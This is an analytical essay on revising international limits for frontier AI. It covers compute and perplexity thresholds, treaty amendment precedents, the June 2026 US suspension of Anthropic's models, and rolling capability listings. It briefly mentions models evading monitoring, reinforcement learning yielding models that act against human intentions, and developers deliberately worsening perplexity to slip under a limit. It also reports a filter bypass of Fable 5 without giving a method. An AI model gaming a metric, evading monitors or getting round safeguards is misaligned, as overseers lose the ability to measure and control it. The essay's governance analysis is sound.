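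Developers can also estimate training compute before they start training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check it without learning the developer's secrets. They calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A developer would need about 5,300 such chips to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in two of the drafts, in a week.

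### What a fixed amount of computing can produce

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a compute threshold loosens. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from language models released up to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If it halves every h months, a training run T months from now will match the performance of a run today that uses 2^(T/h) times as much compute.

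Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations and leaves it there for forty months, about as long as the 2025 Stockholm listings took to reach a decision. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would fall by a factor of 32 in that time. A developer who stayed just under the limit could then build a model that would have needed 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. The factor would be about 7 if the halving time were 14 months and 256 if it were five.

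The eight-month halving time may now be too long, since the estimate predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Larger training runs account for some of that growth, so it doesn't provide a new halving time.

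Work done after the main training run adds to the drift. Heim and Koessler cite research that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Today's models already have part of that gain, so the factor of 32 shouldn't be multiplied by the full 20. If these techniques improved by a further factor of five over the forty months, the total would be 160. Users can also get better results by using more computing power for each answer, which a training total doesn't count.

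Treaty drafters would have to decide which computing to count. The EU's AI Act suggests including the computing used for everything a developer does to improve a model before release. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computing, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. That reason has weakened since companies began spending heavily on reinforcement learning.

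They also thought it unlikely that such improvements would let a model overtake others with far more pre-training. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after an unusually large pre-training run, seems to count against this view. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

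### The limits in three drafts

The oldest of the three drafts, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban models above 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10²¹. States would review the ban's threshold a year after the treaty took effect and at least yearly after that. An international agency would eventually adjust both thresholds, but the draft only obliges states to negotiate about creating that agency.

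The draft says its thresholds will probably need lowering as algorithms improve. Its definition of FLOP could also go out of date, because it covers only 32-bit operations. Heim and Koessler's chip example uses 16-bit operations, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft bases its training cost estimate on 8-bit ones. A developer could argue that neither kind counts. Heim and Koessler recommend that laws refer to "operations".

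The institute's draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, also bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The treaty's Executive Council could revise these limits. All parties would meet every three years, although according to the commentary they may need to meet more often.

The two drafts set the ban at the same level, 10²⁴ operations, but they came out two years apart. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, 10²⁴ operations in late 2025 could produce what would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ in late 2023, so the newer ban is considerably looser in practice.

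Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their compute limit will be more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a legal training run could match it after sixteen months, before the first three-year conference. They propose restricting research on algorithms too. This would slow the improvement directly, but research is harder to detect than a building full of chips, and their plan for verifying the restrictions includes interviews and whistleblowers.

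The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, also uses a compute threshold, above which developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. The proposals they reviewed begin regulation anywhere from 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's draft, to 10²⁵, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. That ten-thousandfold difference equals almost nine years of progress in algorithms at the eight-month rate. At a first review, states might well spend more time arguing about whether the original number was right than about how outdated it had become.

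The table shows how much more a fixed amount of computing could achieve by the end of each review interval.

| Review interval | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, roughly what Heim and Koessler advise | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months, the longest Miotti and Wasil allow | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 36 months, between Scher and colleagues' conferences | 5.9 times | 23 times | 147 times |

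The bottom row shows the worst case, because the Executive Council could act between conferences. Under any of the drafts, a review helps only if states agree on a new number.

### Revising the number by hand or by rule

Heim and Koessler describe two ways to keep a threshold up to date. The law can set a fixed value and require a regulator to revise it, or it can set a value that changes by rule, for example one that stays at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They would also let regulators override the rule, because no formula can account for everything regulators learn about risk.

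A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep attention on the few leading companies, but models below it would still become more capable. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. The threshold would rise at that rate, and developers would also get more out of each operation, so the best model below the threshold would improve as if its compute had grown elevenfold each year.

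A treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of reach would need a computing-power threshold that falls over time. If it started at 10²⁴ and halved every eight months, it would be at about 3 × 10²² after forty months. States could agree on this schedule once and avoid a vote at every step, but they would be relying on a forecast. If the computing power needed for the ability actually halved every five months, the limit would be eight times too high after forty months. If it halved every fourteen months, the limit would be more than four times too low and would cover models that the treaty had no reason to control.

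There are also arguments for raising a threshold over time. Regulators may find that models just above it are harmless, or society may become better at defending itself. As computing gets cheaper, universities and small companies start to exceed the threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and harder to enforce. A government that wanted looser limits could cite any of these arguments at a review.

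Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it takes more than a fixed amount of computation, 10²⁵ FLOP, to train. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models by criteria such as their number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the main law. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP when Scholefield and colleagues reviewed it in March 2025.

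Whether that number has aged badly depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler read the Act as targeting the most advanced models at any given time, which in mid-2024 meant training runs of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. With fourfold yearly growth, that range would be sixteen times higher by mid-2026, and an unchanged threshold would cover many models that are no longer among the most advanced. But those models would be at least as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2024. The threshold would be too low to single out the most advanced models, and it would also miss some models that match the 2024 ones in ability but were trained with less computing power.

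### Limits based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick that takes better algorithms into account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea. It calls for limits on how far AI surpasses people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Companies would agree on these limits among themselves, though a treaty could adopt the same measure.

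Testers calculate it from the probability q that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. The average of −log q is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 47 percent. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

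A better pre-training algorithm achieves a lower loss with the same compute, so algorithmic progress would not weaken a limit on loss the way it weakens a limit on FLOP. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers perplexity a much better measure than compute for this reason.

Loss should also outlast most benchmarks. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A model cannot reach a perfect score, because nobody can predict every word a person will write, so loss must have a floor above zero. Pachocki concedes that the position of this floor is unknown, but OpenAI's models were still improving in 2026.

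However, a measure can stay precise while the danger it stands for changes. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that perplexity barely differed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. If a treaty had set its limit slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI could have stayed within it until late 2025 while its models learned to reason through long problems.

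### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 142.5. A later model, o3, scored 149, and Lorica puts its loss at roughly GPT-4o's level too. If these scores use the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they seem to, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped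 the less capable model first.

Developers could also worsen a model's perplexity on purpose while barely reducing its real ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones.

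Perplexity can mislead even when nobody cheats, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model does not always get the better perplexity score. Suppose one model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.001 the tenth time. Its average loss is about 0.79. A second model gives the correct word 0.6 eight times and 0.2 twice, and both times it gives 0.2 it rates a wrong word as more likely. The second model makes twice as many mistakes, yet its average loss is lower, at 0.73.

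Kaplan's last objection is that companies unable to improve pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be bound by any limit the two companies agreed, so it has a stake in what that limit is. Even so, the scores of OpenAI's models support the first objection.

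Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and still favour a limit on perplexity, as long as a reasonable third party applies it. They expect companies to amend the standard as they discover loopholes. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them. If the limit were later relaxed, or a company broke it, capabilities could jump quickly. A compute threshold has the same problem, so each revision would be riskier than one would expect from the change in the number.

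Perplexity scores from different companies would also be hard to compare under a treaty, because models divide text into pieces in different ways and developers train and test them on different data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. That party would have to keep the text out of every developer's training data, and rival governments would have to trust it to do so. Inspectors can check a FLOP count against chips and electricity use, but to check perplexity they would need access to the model as it was before its later training, a version companies seldom share.

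Besides loss, Kaplan would track what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two depend on capability evaluations, so those results would also go out of date. To track the third, governments would need information from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work on its premises and check those figures. A treaty body could use such figures only if every major developer, including those in China, admitted evaluators on similar terms.

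## How faster treaty procedures have worked

Several treaties can change a list or a technical rule in much less than the four or five years a Stockholm listing takes. The treaties on chemical weapons, narcotic drugs, the ozone layer and ship safety have all done so within two years of a formal proposal or expert recommendation, and once within four months. Their drafters used different methods to save time, and each method had a drawback.

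### Chemical weapons: a deadline for every step

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Its three schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

Changing the main text is extremely hard. A single negative vote defeats an amendment, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The schedules have a much faster route, which the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out:

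1. A party sends its proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty.
2. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
3. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. Parties have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation becomes final.
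5. If even one party objects, the full conference decides at its next session. It needs a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
6. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the director-general announces it, unless the council or conference sets a different period.

An uncontested change therefore takes about a year, and no party can opt out.

States first used this route for the Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. In March 2018 attackers used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. That summer a woman in nearby Amesbury died after spraying her wrists with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

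On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, according to the decision text published by the Government of Canada. Kelle (2022) reports in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the council recommended the proposal 90 days later, on 14 January 2019, and that Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it.

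Russia had meanwhile made its own five-part proposal. The council rejected it in February, largely because the OPCW's technical staff had found that one part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the joint proposal. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. Both proposals then had to wait for the conference in November.

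The wait left time for a compromise. Russia wanted to merge the proposals, but the three sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed part, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The official notice came on 10 December 2019, and the changes took legal force on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020).

The process took 600 days:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Proposal to council recommendation | 90 |
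| Recommendation to Russia's objection | 85 |
| Objection to conference decision | 232 |
| Decision to official notice | 13 |
| Notice to legal force | 180 |

Without the objections, the joint proposal could have entered into force in October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did. Russia could delay the listing but not veto it, so it probably had a reason to bargain.

The deadlines still allowed a serious technical review, as the rejection of the fifth part of Russia's proposal shows, but they left less time to decide how much the new entries should cover. According to Kelle, the two families in the joint proposal include about 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, and Russia complained that some might not be very toxic. Yet the list had gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) pointed out in *Updating the CWC* that one new entry covered only a single compound and that another family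 of Novichoks was missing.

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the listing took effect, an attacker poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on any schedule. Its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The attack was still illegal because the ban on using chemical weapons doesn't depend on the schedules, but a treaty that controlled only what it listed would not have covered it.

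The 600 days also leave out a much longer delay. Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, kept them out of the treaty negotiations for fear of exposing their sources and helping other countries make the agents. A former Soviet chemist published the structures in a book about ten years before the Salisbury attack. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the agents in 2011 but could not verify what they found. Deadlines start only when a government makes a proposal, and a government with secret evidence about an AI system might hesitate to make one for the same reasons.

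### Drug control: a vote every March

Two treaties control most internationally restricted drugs. The 1961 Single Convention covers narcotics such as opioids, and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers others, including synthetic cannabinoids. Under both, a World Health Organization (WHO) expert committee reviews a substance and recommends whether to control it. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on the recommendations at its annual session in March.

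Under Article 3 of the 1961 convention, a listing needs only a simple majority and binds each party on the day that party receives notice. A party has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but the listing stays in force in the meantime. Under Article 17 of the 1971 convention, a listing needs a two-thirds majority of the commission's members, or 36 votes. It takes effect after 180 days under Article 2, and a party can decline some of the controls in exceptional circumstances if it still applies a required minimum.

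Under the 1961 convention, the commission can also require all parties to treat a new substance as if it were on Schedule I while WHO is still reviewing it. The 1971 convention only requires parties to consider provisional controls of their own.

The listing of isotonitazepyne shows how fast the ordinary route can be. The drug is a nitazene, one of a family of potent synthetic opioids, and has been found in fake medicines sold as coloured tablets, according to WHO (2026). WHO's recommendation was public by late January 2026. In March the commission voted 48 to 0 to add the drug to Schedule I, with Qatar abstaining, as a United Nations transcript records. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) reports that the UN notified governments on 29 May and that the listing took effect the same day. The process took about four months from the public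 recommendation, including eleven weeks between the vote and the notice.

The commission acted on very few cases. Laboratories in 11 countries had identified the drug, but UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, knew of only three deaths and one hospital admission in which blood samples contained it. So few cases can be enough because the test under the 1961 convention is whether a substance's liability to abuse and its harms are similar to those of drugs already on the list. When WHO presented another nitazene at the same session, it cited laboratory studies of how the drug binds to receptors. The Stockholm committee members who objected to read-across for brominated dioxins would probably have asked for more evidence.

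Producers can take advantage of a list that names one molecule at a time. In March 2025 the commission voted 49 to 0 to list protonitazepyne, according to CND Blog's *Item 5 Implementation of the international drug control treaties* (2025). Isotonitazepyne contains the same atoms in a slightly different arrangement, yet it needed its own review and its own vote a year later. The commission listed four nitazenes in 2025, including protonitazepyne, and two more in 2026.

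New drugs appear much faster than the commission can list them. UNODC's *Five NPS and one medicine "scheduled" at the 68th Session* (2025) reports that UNODC had recorded 1,300 new psychoactive substances by the 2025 session. UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026) puts the total at 1,444 a year later, when the commission added three substances to its lists. The comparison overstates the problem, because many new drugs never spread widely and UNODC tries to direct attention to the most harmful and persistent ones. But anyone willing to alter a molecule can expect at least a year outside international control. Listing a whole class of drugs at once would close much of this gap, and some countries already do so in their own laws.

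A fast vote also cannot make up for starting the listing process late. MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid that the commission listed in 2026, first appeared in 2015. Reports were rare until recently, then rose from 5 in 2023 to 18 in 2024. The listing took effect on 25 November 2026, eleven years after the first report.

Removing or rechecking an entry is slower still. WHO recently completed its first critical review of coca leaf in more than 30 years. Its experts found that traditional leaf chewing and coca tea do not appear to pose significant public health risks, but they recommended keeping the leaf on Schedule I because it is easily turned into cocaine. That may be the right decision, but a 30-year gap between reviews would make little sense for AI evaluation evidence, which lasts months.

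### The ozone layer: tightening limits already agreed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an adjustment, which binds all of them without ratification.

Under Article 2, paragraph 9 of the Montreal Protocol, the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the annual meeting of the parties. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary circulates it, so the shortest possible time from proposal to effect is about a year, as under the chemical weapons procedure.

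In 2007 the parties used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, chemicals that many refrigerator and air conditioner manufacturers had adopted in place of the more damaging CFCs. Governments had to submit proposals by mid-March. The parties agreed in September, and the adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008, fourteen months after the deadline. Developed countries had to phase out nearly all HCFCs by 2020 instead of 2030, and developing countries by 2030 instead of 2040.

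Developing countries accepted the earlier dates partly because the protocol has a fund that helps them pay for the change. The parties also knew a good deal about the chemicals, since expert panels under the protocol assess the science, the alternatives and the costs at least every four years.

Adjustments apply only to substances that are already controlled. By ratifying the protocol and its amendments, a state accepts controls on particular chemicals and agrees that the parties may later change the amounts and dates. It has not agreed to controls on other chemicals, which might affect other industries and cost far more. Paragraph 10 therefore requires an amendment to add a substance, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

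The difference mattered when companies replaced HCFCs with HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments first proposed adding HFCs in 2009. The parties agreed on the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019 for the states that had ratified it. Adding HFCs took about ten years, compared with fourteen months for tightening the limits on HCFCs. The tighter HCFC limits had given companies another reason to adopt HFCs before any international limit applied to them.

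An AI treaty could use a similar rule to lower a compute threshold. Adding a new kind of dangerous ability would probably require an amendment, as adding HFCs did, unless states had agreed in advance to treat it as an adjustment.

### Ship safety: silence counts as consent

After the failed amendments of 1966 to 1973, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) turned to tacit acceptance. Its 1974 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) uses this procedure for nearly all technical rules.

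Under Article VIII of SOLAS, the IMO circulates a proposed change at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties to the treaty may vote in the committee, and adoption requires a two-thirds majority of those voting. The change then counts as accepted after two years, or after as little as one year if the committee chooses, and enters into force six months later. The shortest time from circulation to legal force is therefore two years, including eighteen months after adoption.

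Objections made before the deadline block a change if they come from more than a third of the parties, or from a smaller number whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. A party that objects on its own doesn't have to apply the change, and any party can delay applying it by up to a year.

The committee used the shortest period after the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized on 6 March 1987, killing 193 people. The ferry had left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge minutes earlier with its bow doors open. On 21 April 1988 the committee adopted rules requiring, among other things, bridge indicators showing whether such doors are closed. The rules took effect on 22 October 1989, about two years and seven months after the disaster.

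The danger of sailing a ferry with its doors open was obvious, and the remedy was cheap. The IMO later used the same procedure, tacit acceptance, for a much broader set of rules. In December 2002, after the September 11 attacks, governments adopted a security code for ships and ports that took effect on 1 July 2004. Tacit acceptance made the code binding on time, but it did not speed up staff training or plan approval, and many ports and ships still lacked approved security plans on that day.

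The IMO has since slowed the procedure because frequent changes burdened governments and shipbuilders. In 2014 the committee agreed that most SOLAS amendments should enter into force only once every four years, with exceptions for urgent cases. States that gain a fast procedure may therefore decide to use it less often than they could.

### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Shortest time | Dated case | Who can block | Binds dissenting states? |
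|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | About 12 months from proposal | Novichoks: 20 months | One state can force a conference vote, where just over a third can defeat the change | Yes |
| 1961 drug convention | No fixed minimum | Isotonitazepyne: about 4 months from published advice | Half of the commission members voting | Yes |
| 1971 drug convention | 6 months from notice | MDMB-FUBINACA: 10 months from published advice | 18 of the 53 commission members | Yes, but they can decline some controls |
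| Montreal Protocol adjustments | About 12 months from proposal | HCFCs: 14 months | Just over a third of those voting, or half of either the developed or the developing countries | Yes |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | About 24 months from circulation | Ferry doors: 18 months from adoption | More than a third of parties, or those with half the world's tonnage | No, if they object in time |

The listing times start at different points, so the drug conventions look faster than they are. The four months for isotonitazepyne began after WHO's experts had already finished their review.

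Even so, the record weakens one argument against faster listing, that states will accept it only if they can opt out of each change. SOLAS does let states opt out, but the other treaties bind dissenting states, in most cases with no opt-out. States agreed to this when they joined, and only for a limited set of decisions. Under the drug conventions, they even agreed to let decisions be made by a commission on which most of them have no seat.

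If the AI time horizons that METR measures doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold in the year an uncontested chemical weapons listing takes. Even these procedures would therefore be too slow for a finding that no system has a dangerous ability.

### What made speed possible

These procedures were probably faster mainly because states had already agreed on the controls. When states added the Novichoks to Schedule 1, they already knew which declarations and inspections would follow. A government voting on a nitazene knows what Schedule I requires, and a Montreal adjustment changes only amounts and dates. But the Stockholm committee has to work out possible controls and exemptions for each chemical, which takes a full stage of its review. Governments have not agreed whether listing an AI ability should lead to a ban, a licence, tests before release or limits on who may use the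 model.

The listings were also narrow in scope. The OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, and WHO recognises no medical use for isotonitazepyne, so few legitimate businesses had a reason to resist. A large AI model that can attack a network can also write software, teach students and help owners find and fix flaws in their systems. States could narrow the scope by controlling particular uses or forms of access, but they would then have to judge whether safeguards work, and evidence about safeguards is one of the less durable kinds.

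Settled science helped, but states only needed to agree on which facts were enough to act on, even if their knowledge was incomplete. The drug conventions require similarity to a listed drug, and there was little doubt about what caused the ferry disaster. Evidence about AI partly meets such a standard, since demonstrated abilities are much less disputed than estimates of added risk.

AI still has few leading producers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American companies with a clear lead, along with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In 1987 a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made limits easier to negotiate and check. Nitazenes were listed quickly even though clandestine laboratories make them in many places,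 but a listing achieves less when there are many producers to find. The advantage of having few producers could also shrink for AI as developers publish the weights of capable models, because anyone with enough computing power can then run them.

AI meets the condition of concentrated production and partly meets that of settled evidence, but it lacks a narrow scope and prior agreement on controls. States could agree on controls by negotiating the consequences of a listing before they list anything, but the many uses of a single model would remain a problem however they wrote the treaty.

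### The American order of June 2026

A single government can act much faster than any of these treaty bodies. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

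The order followed the report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's filters. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls lasted eighteen days, less than a third of the time the OPCW's director-general has to evaluate a proposal.

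This speed had benefits. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers would have lost access to it almost at once. The government and Anthropic used the pause to examine the report and test a new filter. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses. The government reversed its decision within weeks, which few treaty bodies could do.

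The dispute also showed, as Anthropic acknowledged, that governments had no agreed measure of when a bypass was serious enough to justify action. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a bypass on four points: how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A treaty body would need something similar to make emergency decisions consistently.

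It is unclear how much danger the order removed. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the flaws the bypass revealed were minor and already known, and that even Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model the order did not affect, could find them. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost very little. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

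Legal scholars also doubted that export controls were the right tool. The Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials had used such letters fairly often for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the model stays on servers in the United States while customers abroad use it, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but describes the order as a "standardless export letter" and warns that it could have shut out some of the researchers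 needed to fix the problem.

Other critics were more concerned about how officials might use the power. Ten days before the letter, a presidential order on AI had said it created no mandatory licensing for new models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the Commerce Department then imposed exactly that, with less process than the voluntary scheme offered. The Center for American Progress thinks other companies understood the threat. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a broad release on 8 July.

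The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. This made it hard to tell a security decision from a punishment. Officials could have reduced suspicion by publishing their reasons and the standard they applied. In October, the government had still not released its framework for reviewing new models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

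These critics mainly object to secrecy and the lack of rules, and few reject emergency powers altogether. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent legal process.

Foreign users had another grievance because their governments had no part in the decision that cut off their access. A technology industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Governments that worry about this might prefer an international procedure, even a slower one.

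Such a procedure could take less than 600 days. In the Novichok case, the director-general evaluated the joint proposal in 59 days and the council made its recommendation a month later. An international body that could impose temporary controls after the first 90 days would still be much slower than the Commerce Department, but it could give governments a published evaluation and a vote before it acted.

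## How a continuously revised list of AI capabilities could work

Even if states vote quickly to list an AI capability, the evidence for the entry keeps ageing afterwards. A rolling listing would address this by making states regularly renew or drop each entry. The design below is an inference from treaty practice, developers' safety policies and recent regulation.

### The parts of the procedure

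Each finding would need an expiry date, so that states don't rely on a result that nobody has checked for years. The date should depend on the kind of claim. A finding that a model broke into a test network might stay valid for a year or more, while a finding that no model can do so might expire after three months. A finding that safeguards work might expire as soon as someone reports a way around them.

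Expiry dates alone wouldn't help if models changed a lot between the proposal and the decision, so testers would repeat the tests on current models shortly before the vote. They should publish their method and scoring rule first, so that nobody can adjust the criteria after seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers already preregister their tests this way, but warns that testers often discover flaws in a design only once they start. A treaty could let testers change the method if they recorded the reason.

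A provisional listing would control the danger during the review and lapse on a fixed date unless the conference of the parties confirmed it. But the deadline may not force a decision. American officials imposed temporary controls on fentanyl-like drugs in 2018, and Congress extended them repeatedly before making them permanent in 2025.

A conference that meets every year or two can't run tests or react to new models. States would need a standing technical body for this, and they would probably want to limit its powers. The body could commission tests, apply provisional controls from a set that states had already agreed on, and keep a list of examples, but it could not create new controls or extend a provisional listing indefinitely.

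The annex would list a class of ability in wording that rarely changes, while the technical body would update its list of example models every few months.

### Retesting rules that already exist

Developers have several years' experience with rules of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. In nine of them, the company states when or how often it will test its models. The table combines METR's comparison with newer policies from Anthropic and Meta.

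| Policy or rule | Fixed interval | What triggers an earlier check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | Releasing a significantly more capable model, or finding that an internal one poses much greater risks |
| Microsoft | A first-stage test at least every six months | Certain stages of training and release |
| Naver | Tests every three months, as a goal | A sixfold increase in performance |
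| Google DeepMind | None | Meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance |
| Meta | None for models | A major incident, or wider access to the model |
| EU code of practice | An updated report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models | Reason to think the case for a model's safety no longer holds |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Release of a new or substantially modified model |

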